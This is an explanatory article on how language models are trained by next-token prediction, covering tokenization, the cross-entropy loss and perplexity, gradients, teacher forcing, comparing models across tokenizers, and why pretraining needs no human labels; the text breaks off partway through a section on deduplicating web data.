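# Next-token prediction by maximum likelihood: how language models are trained without human labels, and where likelihood stops measuring usefulness

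## What is a language model, and what is it asked to predict?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which got most of their knowledge from training on this task, called next-token prediction. Developers take ordinary text, such as web pages, books and computer code, and adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Statisticians call this general method maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model settings that make the observed data most probable.

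Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that people also use "language model" to mean the assistant that holds a conversation and carries out tasks. In the technical sense, the term means only the predictor, and turning the predictor into an assistant takes a good deal of further work.

### One sentence through a model

Jurafsky and Martin use the example "So long and thanks for". A reader who knows Douglas Adams's novels will expect "all", then "the", then "fish". A language model has to calculate a similar prediction.

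Before the calculation starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, units drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with the space attached, and rarer words are split into parts. Other languages take more tokens per word. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but takes 27 tokens, three of them for *Trägheit* (inertia). The size of the vocabulary is a design choice. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Five have a vocabulary of 250,624 entries. The sixth, meant for phones, has only 64,256, so it needs more tokens for the same text.

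The tokens so far are called the context. The model itself is a neural network, a very long calculation made up mostly of multiplication and addition. Its result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which the largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion. The network turns each token of the context into a list of numbers, combines and transforms these lists through many layers (61 in that model), and produces one score for each entry in the vocabulary. A last step turns the scores into probabilities by rescaling them so that they are all positive and sum to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" gets .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. A real model would also give a small probability to every other entry, including very unlikely ones such as "wasn't".

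The model learns those probabilities through training. Its parameters start as roughly random numbers, so its first predictions are noise. Suppose the sentence in the training text continues with "all". For each parameter, the training program works out whether a small increase or a small decrease would have raised the probability the model gave to "all", then moves the parameter slightly in that direction. Since the probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of "all" lowers the total for the other tokens. The same sentence also provides a token to predict at every earlier position ("long" after "So", "and" after "So long"), and in practice the program combines many positions before each step. Each step changes the model very little, but a large model trains on trillions of tokens.

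To generate text, the software runs the same network with the parameters frozen. It picks one token, for instance by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the text is finished. If it picked "all", the context is now "So long and thanks for all", and in the textbook's illustration the next token is "the" with probability .77, "your" with .17 and "our" with .04. Models that generate text from left to right in this way are called autoregressive.

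The network does the same thing in training and generation, but the context comes from a different source. In training, the context is always the real text. If the model gives "the" the highest probability where the text has "all", the next prediction still follows "all". In generation there is no real continuation, so each token the model picks becomes part of the context for every later prediction, and nothing checks it against a right answer.

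A model could do well in training simply by memorising, so researchers judge it on held-out text, which they exclude from training. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) divided the Brown corpus, 1,181,041 words of varied English, in a way that is still typical. The first 800,000 words were for training, the next 200,000 for choosing between versions of the model, and the remaining 181,041 for the final test. The paper reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave a predictor just as uncertain, so lower is better. One of its networks reached a perplexity of 182 on the training words and 268 on the test words. The test figure is the one that matters, because it measures how well the network predicts text it was not trained on.

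### Pretraining, and what a base model does with a question

Developers train a large model in stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest, and usually consists of next-token prediction on a broad body of text. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and four of the smaller ones on about 22 trillion. The data included web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature, and material in many languages. About 10 trillion of these tokens are synthetic, meaning that other software produced or rewrote them, so such models no longer learn to predict only text that people wrote.

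A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Many developers now continue the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, a stage they call mid-training. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents and more records of software agents at work. Post-training then uses chosen examples, preferences or rewards to shape how the model behaves. The K2 Team made five specialised versions of its largest model, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. Each version attempted tasks, an automatic checker scored the results, and training favoured the attempts that succeeded. The team then merged the five versions into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations.

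Post-training uses far less text than pretraining but has a disproportionately large effect on behaviour. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, less than one percent as many. The demonstrations used at the end of training for the largest K2-Horizon model totalled 330 billion tokens, about two percent of the number used in its pretraining.

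The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which compares GPT-3, a large base model from 2020, with InstructGPT, a post-trained version. The prompt (the text a user gives the model to continue) asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the output OpenAI printed, GPT-3 replied with four more requests, to explain the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon and took pictures.

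GPT-3 was trained to predict text rather than to help the person typing, and its reply is a plausible prediction. A line like that, found on a web page with nothing around it, could well come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 was continuing the prompt as if it were text on some random web page.

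A base model can answer a question when an answer is the likely continuation of the prompt. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", "Charles" is a probable next token, and once "Charles" is appended, "Darwin" becomes probable. Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to the many lists of questions and answers on the web. Much of the early skill in using GPT-3 lay in wording prompts to make an answer the likely continuation.

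### Where the task came from

The prediction task is much older than today's language models. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated text as a series of symbols, each chosen with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. He generated samples to illustrate this. Drawing letters with equal probability gave "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Drawing each word with probabilities that depended only on the previous word gave "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", which is meaningless, though any four consecutive words could appear in a real sentence. A few years later, Shannon had people guess text letter by letter to measure how predictable English is.

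Models of this kind are called n-gram models. They estimate a word's probability as the share of times it followed the preceding *n* − 1 words in the training text. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM developed them for speech recognition between 1975 and 1985 and coined the term "language model". Most combinations of words never appear in the training text, however large it is. Bengio and colleagues calculated that a full table for sequences of ten words, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would need about 10<sup>50</sup> numbers. In practice, n-gram models therefore mostly used only the previous one or two words, and relied on shorter combinations when a longer one had not appeared in the training text. They also took no account of similarity between words, so having "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in the training text barely raised the probability of "A dog was running in a room".

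The 2003 paper replaced the table with a neural network. Each word got its own list of 30 to 100 numbers, which the network adjusted during training along with its other parameters. Words that occur in similar places end up with similar lists, which lead to similar probabilities, so a sentence about a cat helps the model predict a sentence about a dog. As in modern models, training maximised the log-probability of the training text, with a small penalty on large parameters. In both of the paper's tests, the best system averaged the network's predictions with those of an n-gram table. The best n-gram model's perplexity was about 24 percent higher than this system's on the test portion of the Brown corpus, but only 8 percent higher on a larger collection of news text. Training on the news text took three weeks on 40 processors, too much computation for the improvement to be worthwhile in a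 speech recogniser at the time.

Before OpenAI's GPT series, language models mostly served as components of larger systems, such as speech recognisers or translation systems. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), which introduced the first GPT, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues made prediction the first stage of training for a range of language tasks. They trained a transformer, a network design introduced the year before that handles long contexts well, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it further on each task with labelled examples, which people had marked with the correct answer. The model beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed that larger models could often perform a task without labelled examples, by continuing a prompt that described it.

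Within months of the first GPT's release, Google's BERT overtook it on the benchmarks of the day. BERT was trained to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. *The Objective Wars*, a newsletter history of these training tasks, attributes the eventual success of next-token prediction to the field's shift from classifying text to generating it, which GPT-3 did the most to bring about. Next-token prediction has been the standard first stage of training for text-generating models ever since.

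That leaves three questions. Why does the task need no labels, when the first GPT still needed them for everything after pretraining? Why does it scale, so that models kept improving as developers went from 7,000 books to 22 trillion tokens with essentially the same objective? And when is likely text also useful? Four more requests about gravity and evolution can be a reasonable guess at the next lines of a web page, but they don't help a six-year-old.

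## How is the training loss computed, and what does minimising it achieve?

Training a language model means changing its parameters a little at a time to lower one number, the loss. The loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the tokens that actually come next. Its formula follows from maximum likelihood, using one rule about probabilities and one about logarithms.

### From the probability of a text to an average per token

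Maximum likelihood needs the probability of a whole text, but the network only produces probabilities for the next token. The chain rule of probability connects the two. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For a text of three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

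The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, so predicting one token at a time introduces no approximation, and it saves a great deal of work. Most K2-Horizon models use a vocabulary of 250,624 entries, which allows about 16 quadrillion possible texts of just three tokens. The number grows exponentially with length, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) note in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, so no model could store a separate probability for every text. A network that scores 250,624 possible next tokens can instead give a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

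Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to make this product, taken over all the training text, as large as possible.

Products like this soon become unmanageable. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.2 each have a joint probability of about 10<sup>−699</sup>, which is too small for a computer's ordinary number formats. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which avoids the problem. Since a larger number always has a larger logarithm, the parameters that maximise the sum also maximise the product. Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so developers flip the sign and minimise. Dividing by the number of tokens then makes long and short texts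 comparable:

loss = −(ln 0.2 + ln 0.05 + ln 0.5) / 3 = (1.61 + 3.00 + 0.69) / 3 = 1.77

The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

More than half of the total here comes from the one token to which the model assigned a low probability. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token's loss rises without limit as its probability approaches zero. Halving a token's probability always adds 0.69 nats, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

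The same quantity has several names. "Cross-entropy" comes from a more general formula that compares predicted probabilities with the correct ones. Jurafsky and Martin explain in their chapter *Large Language Models* that the formula simplifies here because the correct probability is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other, which leaves only one term. OpenAI recently published a chart for its base models that uses the name "log-perplexity". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the same average of negative natural logarithms.

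Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the example it is e<sup>1.77</sup>, or 5.85, which is also the cube root of 1/0.005. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/5.85, about 0.17, would have the same loss. A model that gives every entry in its vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary. With 250,624 entries, its loss is 12.43 nats, which is roughly where training starts. Differences look larger in perplexity than in loss. The 2003 network of Bengio and colleagues had perplexities of 182 on its training words and 268 on its test words, which correspond to losses of 5.20 and 5.59 nats.

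### How one token changes the model

To lower the loss, the training program needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. This set of responses is the gradient, and the calculation starts at the scores the network produces just before the probabilities. The function that turns scores into probabilities, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total of the results. If z<sub>v</sub> is the score of token v and y is the token that actually came next, the loss for that one prediction is:

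loss = −z<sub>y</sub> + ln(sum of e<sup>z</sup> over the whole vocabulary)

The derivative of the second term with respect to any score z<sub>v</sub> is e<sup>z<sub>v</sub></sup> divided by the sum, which is p<sub>v</sub>, the probability the model gave to token v. The first term subtracts 1 for the observed token only, so the gradient is p<sub>v</sub> − 1 for that token and p<sub>v</sub> for every other token. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives the full derivation in a few lines.

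Take a vocabulary of three tokens with predicted probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and suppose the second one occurs:

(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.5, −0.7, 0.2)

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the second score and lowers the other two. It lowers the first more than the third because the model had given the first a higher probability. Subtracting this gradient directly from the scores would change the probabilities to roughly 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15. In practice, training changes the model's parameters, which also affect every other prediction, and it takes much smaller steps.

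The loss on this token depends only on the 0.3. A model that had predicted (0.7, 0.3, 0) would have the same loss here, and would do badly only when the third token occurred. The loss has no separate penalty for wrong tokens. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that they lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

The correction also shrinks as the prediction improves. If the model gives the observed token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's score is only −0.01. This suits training because most of the change comes from tokens the model predicted badly. But it is a problem for researchers who use gradients to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a confidently predicted token contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and proposes a different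 measure that keeps the signal from such tokens.

The program then works backwards from the scores. It multiplies the differences by the output layer's weights to find how the layer below should have been different, and continues down to the first layer. This procedure is called backpropagation. For each parameter, the program adds up the corrections from every position in every text of the current batch before changing the parameter. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives this sum for the output layer. Some corrections offset each other, and the total is the change that would have improved the batch's predictions as a whole.

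### Every position at once

A passage of 1,000 tokens contains about 1,000 predictions. Running the network separately for each would repeat nearly all the work, since the context for token 500 is the context for token 499 plus one token. A transformer can instead make all the predictions in one pass, and the correct answers are the same passage shifted by one token.

A transformer lets each position draw on information from other positions, an operation called attention. For a passage of *N* tokens, it computes an *N* × *N* table of scores for how much each position should take from each of the others. If the position at "for" could take information from the next position, "all", the network could copy the answer instead of predicting it, a problem that Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Transformers* points out.

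A causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens. Before the attention scores become weights, the program adds minus infinity to every score that connects a position to a later one and leaves the other scores unchanged. A softmax then converts the scores to weights, and because *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get zero weight. In "So long and thanks for all", the position at "So" can use only "So", the position at "long" can use "So long", and the position at "for" can use all five tokens through "for". Each prediction is therefore the same as if the text had ended at that position.

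A single pass also depends on the context in training always being the real text, a practice called teacher forcing. If the model's own guesses went into the context instead, the program would have to wait for each guess before starting on the next prediction. Sun and colleagues trace the method to Williams and Zipser in 1989, when the networks in use still had to read a text one step at a time. A transformer with a causal mask can compute the predictions for every position in the text at once.

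The chain rule requires teacher forcing. The third factor in the product is the probability of x₃ given the x₁ and x₂ that were actually in the text, so conditioning on the model's own guesses would compute something other than the likelihood. As a result, the model isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes.

### The lowest loss a model can reach

Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model can't bring the loss to zero. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and a model gives heads the probability *q* on every toss. The model's average loss over many tosses is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

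| Model's probability of heads | Average loss (nats) | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

A model that gives the true probability has the lowest possible loss, 0.611, which is the coin's entropy. A 50/50 model has a loss of 0.693. The difference of 0.082 is the KL divergence, the part of the loss that comes from having the wrong probabilities.

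The same split works for any number of outcomes. Write p<sub>v</sub> for the true probability of token v in some context and q<sub>v</sub> for the model's. The expected loss is −Σ p<sub>v</sub> ln q<sub>v</sub>, where Σ means the sum over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p<sub>v</sub> ln p<sub>v</sub> gives:

−Σ p<sub>v</sub> ln q<sub>v</sub> = −Σ p<sub>v</sub> ln p<sub>v</sub> + Σ p<sub>v</sub> ln(p<sub>v</sub> / q<sub>v</sub>)

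loss = entropy + KL divergence

The model doesn't affect the first term. The second term, the KL divergence, can't be negative because ln *x* is never more than *x* − 1. Setting *x* = q<sub>v</sub>/p<sub>v</sub>, multiplying by p<sub>v</sub> and summing over v gives Σ p<sub>v</sub> ln(q<sub>v</sub>/p<sub>v</sub>) ≤ Σ q<sub>v</sub> − Σ p<sub>v</sub>. The right-hand side is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence is the negative of the left-hand side, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

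Each position in a text has a different "coin", with its own probabilities for the next word. After "So long and thanks for all the", the next word is easy to predict if the phrase is familiar. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", where the next word could be "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", each with its own frequency. The entropy in the formula is the average uncertainty over all the contexts in the text, easy and hard.

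Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so we can't tell how much of a measured loss of 1.77 is entropy and how much is the model's error, the KL divergence. But if a second model scores 1.70 on the same long text with the same tokenizer, the entropy is the same for both, so the second model's KL divergence must be lower by about 0.07.

The coin example also shows why the logarithm is a good score. Suppose a model's score on each toss were the probability it had given to the outcome. Its average score would be 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1, so the model would do best by giving heads a probability of 1. Accuracy, which counts how often the most likely guess is right, is the same whether the model gives heads 51 percent or 99 percent. With the log loss, any departure from the true probabilities makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call such a score strictly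 proper, a property that Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) discuss in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*.

Minimising the loss fits the model's probabilities to the text, whether or not the text is true. If most pages that ask a certain question give the same wrong answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer most of the probability. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, derive the same split of the loss into entropy and KL divergence for written-out reasoning. A model that matches the data closely enough also learns the data's links between reasoning and answers, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that those answers are correct.

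The KL divergence is also asymmetric. It weights each error by how often the token really occurs, so the loss is very large if the model assigns almost no probability to something people do write, but increases only slightly if the model spreads a little probability over things nobody writes. This asymmetry matters when the model generates text.

### What stands between training and the minimum

The true probabilities have the lowest expected loss, but whether training produces them depends on the data, the model and the optimisation.

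Training uses only a finite sample of text, and the split into entropy and KL divergence also applies to that sample. A model reaches the lowest possible training loss by reproducing the frequencies in the sample. Short contexts recur often enough for these frequencies to give reasonable estimates of the source's probabilities. A context of several thousand tokens has usually occurred only once, with one continuation, so that continuation has probability 1 in the sample. A model that matched this probability would have memorised the text. The gap between 5.20 and 5.59 nats in Bengio and colleagues' network is a mild case of fitting the sample better than the source. With unlimited data, the sample's frequencies would converge to the source's, and the gap would close. Even then, the source would be the mixture of web pages, code and synthetic text that the developers chose.

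The model also has to be able to express the right probabilities, and a softmax can never give exactly zero, because *e* to any finite power is positive. Thrampoulidis proved, for a simplified model in which only the output layer learns, that the loss therefore stays slightly above the entropy of the training data at every finite setting of the parameters. Under certain conditions the loss can get arbitrarily close to that entropy, but only as some of the parameters grow without bound. The gap matters little in practice, since giving an impossible word a probability of one in a billion adds almost nothing to the loss.

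The width of the network might matter more. A model sums up each context in a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, which its output layer turns into scores for a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Such a layer can't produce some sets of probabilities. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that this is less of a limit than it looks. They prove that even two numbers are enough to bring the probability of the most likely next token as close as one likes to its correct value, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

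Godey and Artzi see a larger problem in optimisation. The gradient on the scores has one entry per vocabulary item, and it must pass back through the same narrow layer to reach the rest of the network. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, they found that this step removes 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's size.

Researchers invented a language in which every text is one symbol repeated, to show that a model can fail to learn something it could easily express. Once the first symbol is known, the rest is certain, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and the model's parameters can be set to bring the loss as close to zero as desired. They trained a transformer of 106 million parameters on 41 million tokens of this language, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With 16,384 symbols, the sample printed in the paper repeats its symbol perfectly. With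 131,072, the sample is mostly wrong, and none of the step sizes they tried led to proper learning. Part of the difficulty may come from using the same amount of text in every run, since each symbol appeared only about 300 times with the largest vocabulary, against about 40,000 with the smallest.

Godey and Artzi's experiment on ordinary text is closer to practice. They trained eight models of about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of web text, varying only the width of the output layer, from 32 numbers to 4,096. The widest model reached the narrowest one's final loss about 16 times sooner. The models at 2,048 and 4,096 differed much less, by about half a point in average score on a set of tasks. The lost share of the gradient therefore overstates the harm, since models evidently learn a great deal from the part that remains. But the experiment shows that an ordinary design choice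 can slow training even when the model can still express the right answer.

There is no general proof that gradient descent finds the lowest loss a large network could have. Still, a lower loss on held-out text means that the model's probabilities are closer, on average, to those of the source of that text, though how close they are in absolute terms is unknown.

### Comparing models that cut text differently

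All of these losses are averages per token, and tokens differ from model to model, so a lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. Before training, a K2-Horizon model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 250,624 entries would have a loss of 12.43 nats. The K2-Horizon model meant for phones, with 64,256 entries, would have a loss of 11.07 nats, which is lower only because its vocabulary is smaller, since neither model has learned anything yet.

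A trained model's perplexity also depends on the length of its tokens. For example, two models might be tested on the same 100-byte passage (a byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an English letter takes one). The first cuts it into 25 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token. The second cuts it into 40 shorter tokens and has a loss of 1.25 nats per token. Their perplexities are 7.4 and 3.5, yet both give the passage the same probability, since 25 × 2.0 and 40 × 1.25 are both 50 nats. Each shorter token is easier to predict, but there are more of them. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise using perplexity to compare models that share a tokenizer.

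The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats / ln 2)

For both models above, this is 50 nats over 100 bytes, or 0.5 nats per byte, which is 0.72 bits per byte.

Merging tokens that always occur together does not lower an ideal model's total loss. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) shows this with the example of a collection of text in which "York" always follows "New". After "New", an ideal model gives "York" a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the second token adds nothing to the loss and a single token "New York" would save nothing. Real models aren't ideal, and the way the text is split into tokens can make prediction easier or harder for them, which is a good reason to compare total losses.

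In practice, a model with a lower loss per token can have a higher loss over the whole sequence. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) trained models on molecules written as strings of characters. Models using a notation called SELFIES had the lowest loss per token. But a molecule took about 155 tokens in SELFIES and 47 in the older SMILES notation, so the loss per molecule was higher with SELFIES. Merging common groups of SMILES characters into single tokens raised the loss per token but cut the length to 25 tokens. For models with 32 million parameters or more, the loss per molecule was lower with this method than with splitting the strings atom by atom.

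Bits per byte has its own small inaccuracy. A tokenizer always splits a given text in one standard way, but the vocabulary usually allows others, such as "Y" and "ork" for "York". The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all these splits, but the usual calculation includes only the standard one. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the full sum by sampling and found that it changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 percent in most cases, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex words. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) also found that the standard split's probability was very close to the total.

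A more serious objection is that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this by scoring untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models would all score the same if bits per byte measured only what a model had learned. On English web text, the score was instead best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 and worse with smaller or larger ones, because a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. The method of building the vocabulary also mattered. With 200,000 entries, two published tokenizers differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, more than the entire 0.72 in the example above.

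The untrained model has this head start because developers build vocabularies from text, making common sequences of characters into single tokens. Spreading probability evenly over such a vocabulary already favours common text over gibberish, so the tokenizer captures some of the patterns in text before the network is trained. If a tokenizer instead cuts text into blocks of a fixed number of bytes, the untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte, whatever the block size.

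Subtracting each tokenizer's starting score would remove the head start, but two models that give every text the same probability could then get different scores because their starting scores differed. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can be best only for the true probabilities, equal for equal predictions, and also equal for all untrained models. Bits per byte lacks the third property. It shows which combination of tokenizer and model gives the text more probability, but not how much of the advantage came from training.

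The choice of score can change which vocabulary size looks best. In 2024 Tao and colleagues looked for the best vocabulary size using a score that compares each token's probability with the token's overall frequency. They defended it by citing a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, a close relative of bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the data off the published chart and found that nearly all of the correlation came from mixing small and large models, since larger models do better on both scores. After they removed the effect of model size, the correlation was 0.057. At every model size, bits per character was best with the largest vocabulary in the study, 96,256 entries, while the other score was best with a vocabulary between 10,240 and 48,128 entries.

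## Why does the training need no labels, and what human work does it still use?

To compute the loss, the training program needs a correct answer for every prediction. In earlier machine learning, people often supplied those answers by hand. In next-token prediction, the answer is the next token of the text, so a program can prepare trillions of training examples without anyone looking at them. The training still depends on a great deal of human work, because people write the text and choose which text to use.

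### Shifting the text by one token

Suppose the training text is "So long and thanks for all", which is six tokens. The program makes two copies and drops the last token from one and the first token from the other. The first copy is the input and the second is the list of correct answers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | So | long | and | thanks | for |
| Correct answer | long | and | thanks | for | all |

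At position 3 the model is given "So long and", and the correct answer is "thanks". Nobody has to judge whether "thanks" is right, because the task defines the right answer as the word the author wrote next.

Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the answers come from the data itself. In supervised learning a person attaches the answer, or label, to each example. The mathematics is almost the same. Radford and colleagues trained the first GPT in two stages, and each stage maximised a sum of log-probabilities:

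pretraining: Σ log P(u<sub>i</sub> | u<sub>i−k</sub>, …, u<sub>i−1</sub>)

training on labels: Σ log P(y | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>m</sub>)

In the first sum, u<sub>i</sub> is a token from a book and the context is the *k* tokens before it. In the second sum, the *x*'s are the tokens of an example and *y* is its label. The two sums are similar enough that Radford and colleagues added them in the second stage, giving the next-token sum half weight. The model therefore kept learning to predict the tokens of each labelled example while it learned to predict the label.

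### What an answer costs

To train a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, someone has to read each review and label it. This might take a minute and yields one answer with two possible values. If the review is 300 tokens long, next-token prediction gets about 300 answers from it, each drawn from the full vocabulary, without anyone reading it.

The best-known labelled dataset is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that did much to start the boom in neural networks in 2012. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues gathered candidate pictures from web searches and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check whether each one showed a given thing, such as a particular breed of dog. Workers make mistakes, so several people checked each picture. Nearly 50,000 workers in 167 countries helped produce about 14 million labelled images.

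| | Film reviews | ImageNet | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the answer | A paid reader | Several paid workers | Whoever wrote the text |
| Answers per example | One per review | One per picture | About one per token |
| Cost of another answer | About a minute's reading | A few seconds from each worker | Almost nothing once the text is collected |

Four of the *K2-Horizon* models share a pretraining collection of 22 trillion tokens, which is about 1.5 million answers for every label in ImageNet. At one cent each, that many human labels would cost $220 billion. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for an open model with a trillion parameters. Even small experiments use answers faster than any labelling project could supply them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of preparing web text using test models with only 1.71 billion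 parameters. Each training step used about 2.1 million tokens, more than the 1.28 million images in the version of ImageNet that most researchers trained on.

A token is less useful than a label, though. The label on a film review gives the verdict, which is exactly what the studio wants to know, while most of the review's 300 tokens have little to do with the verdict, and many are easy to guess from grammar alone. But ordinary text is so plentiful and covers so many subjects that a model can learn a good deal from it that is useful for tasks nobody had in mind.

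In 2018, Radford and colleagues presented pretraining as a way to make better use of scarce labels. Labels were slow and expensive to collect, and many fields had few of them. Among their own tasks, the largest labelled set had about 550,000 examples, and one of the smaller ones, on whether two sentences mean the same thing, had about 5,700. They proposed first learning as much as possible from unlabelled text, which didn't have to come from the same field as the task. The labelled stage then added only one small output layer and a few special tokens, and three passes through the labelled examples were enough for most tasks.

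Pretraining made labelled examples more useful but didn't replace them. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with only 2,490 examples, the model got 56 percent right. An earlier system, trained on several labelled tasks at once, had reached 61.7 percent.

### Answers that people had already written

The training uses "no human labels" in the narrow sense that nobody attached answers to the text in order to train the model. But a lot of text contains answers that people wrote for each other. When a school worksheet prints "7 × 8 =" and then "56", the training program treats "56" as the next token, like any other. But "56" is also the solution to a problem, worked out by a teacher, so the model has in effect received a labelled example in arithmetic.

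Translation works the same way. Penedo and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat translated to French is...", where continuing the text means translating the sentence. Bilingual websites and phrase books contain many sentences paired with their translations. On forums, one person asks a question, another answers it and a third corrects the answer. Programmers publish a faulty line of code together with its replacement. Many film reviews end with a star rating, which serves as a label for the review.

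Unlike in a labelled dataset, nobody has marked which tokens in the training text are answers, or checked them. A wrong answer on a forum counts as much as a right one. Coverage is also uneven, since people write down a lot of school arithmetic and very little about how to balance on a bicycle. Pretraining needs no *new* labels, but it reuses answers that people had already given, usually without asking them. Many authors object to this unpaid use of their work, and some have sued. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated copies of books.

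### Choosing the text

Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been running since 2007. Much of it is menus, advertising, gibberish and copies of other pages, so developers have to decide what to keep, and few explain how they do it. MBZUAI (2026), the university behind K2-Horizon, says that most releases described as "open" include only the model's parameters, whereas its own releases also include the training data.

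Early choices of training text relied heavily on judgements that people had already made for other reasons. For GPT-2, OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, so votes on Reddit served as a test of quality. For GPT-3, it trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise pages resembling that collection, Wikipedia and books. Another dataset, CC-100, was filtered by loss. Its developers trained an n-gram model on Wikipedia and kept only web text on which that model had low perplexity, so the text they kept reads like Wikipedia.

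Hugging Face's FineWeb project is unusually well documented. Penedo and colleagues first filtered pages with simple rules. One dropped pages on which no more than 12 percent of lines ended with a punctuation mark, because such pages are often lists of links or keywords. Another, borrowed from an older dataset, dropped any page containing a curly bracket. Many programming languages use curly brackets, and the researchers warn that the finished dataset probably contains little code.

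Removing duplicates also took judgement, since two pages can be nearly the same without being identical. The program breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and condenses them into 112 numbers. The method is designed so that two pages agree on any one of these numbers with probability *s*, where *s* is the share of sequences they have in common. The numbers are in 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group:

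probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s<sup>8</sup>)<sup>14</sup>

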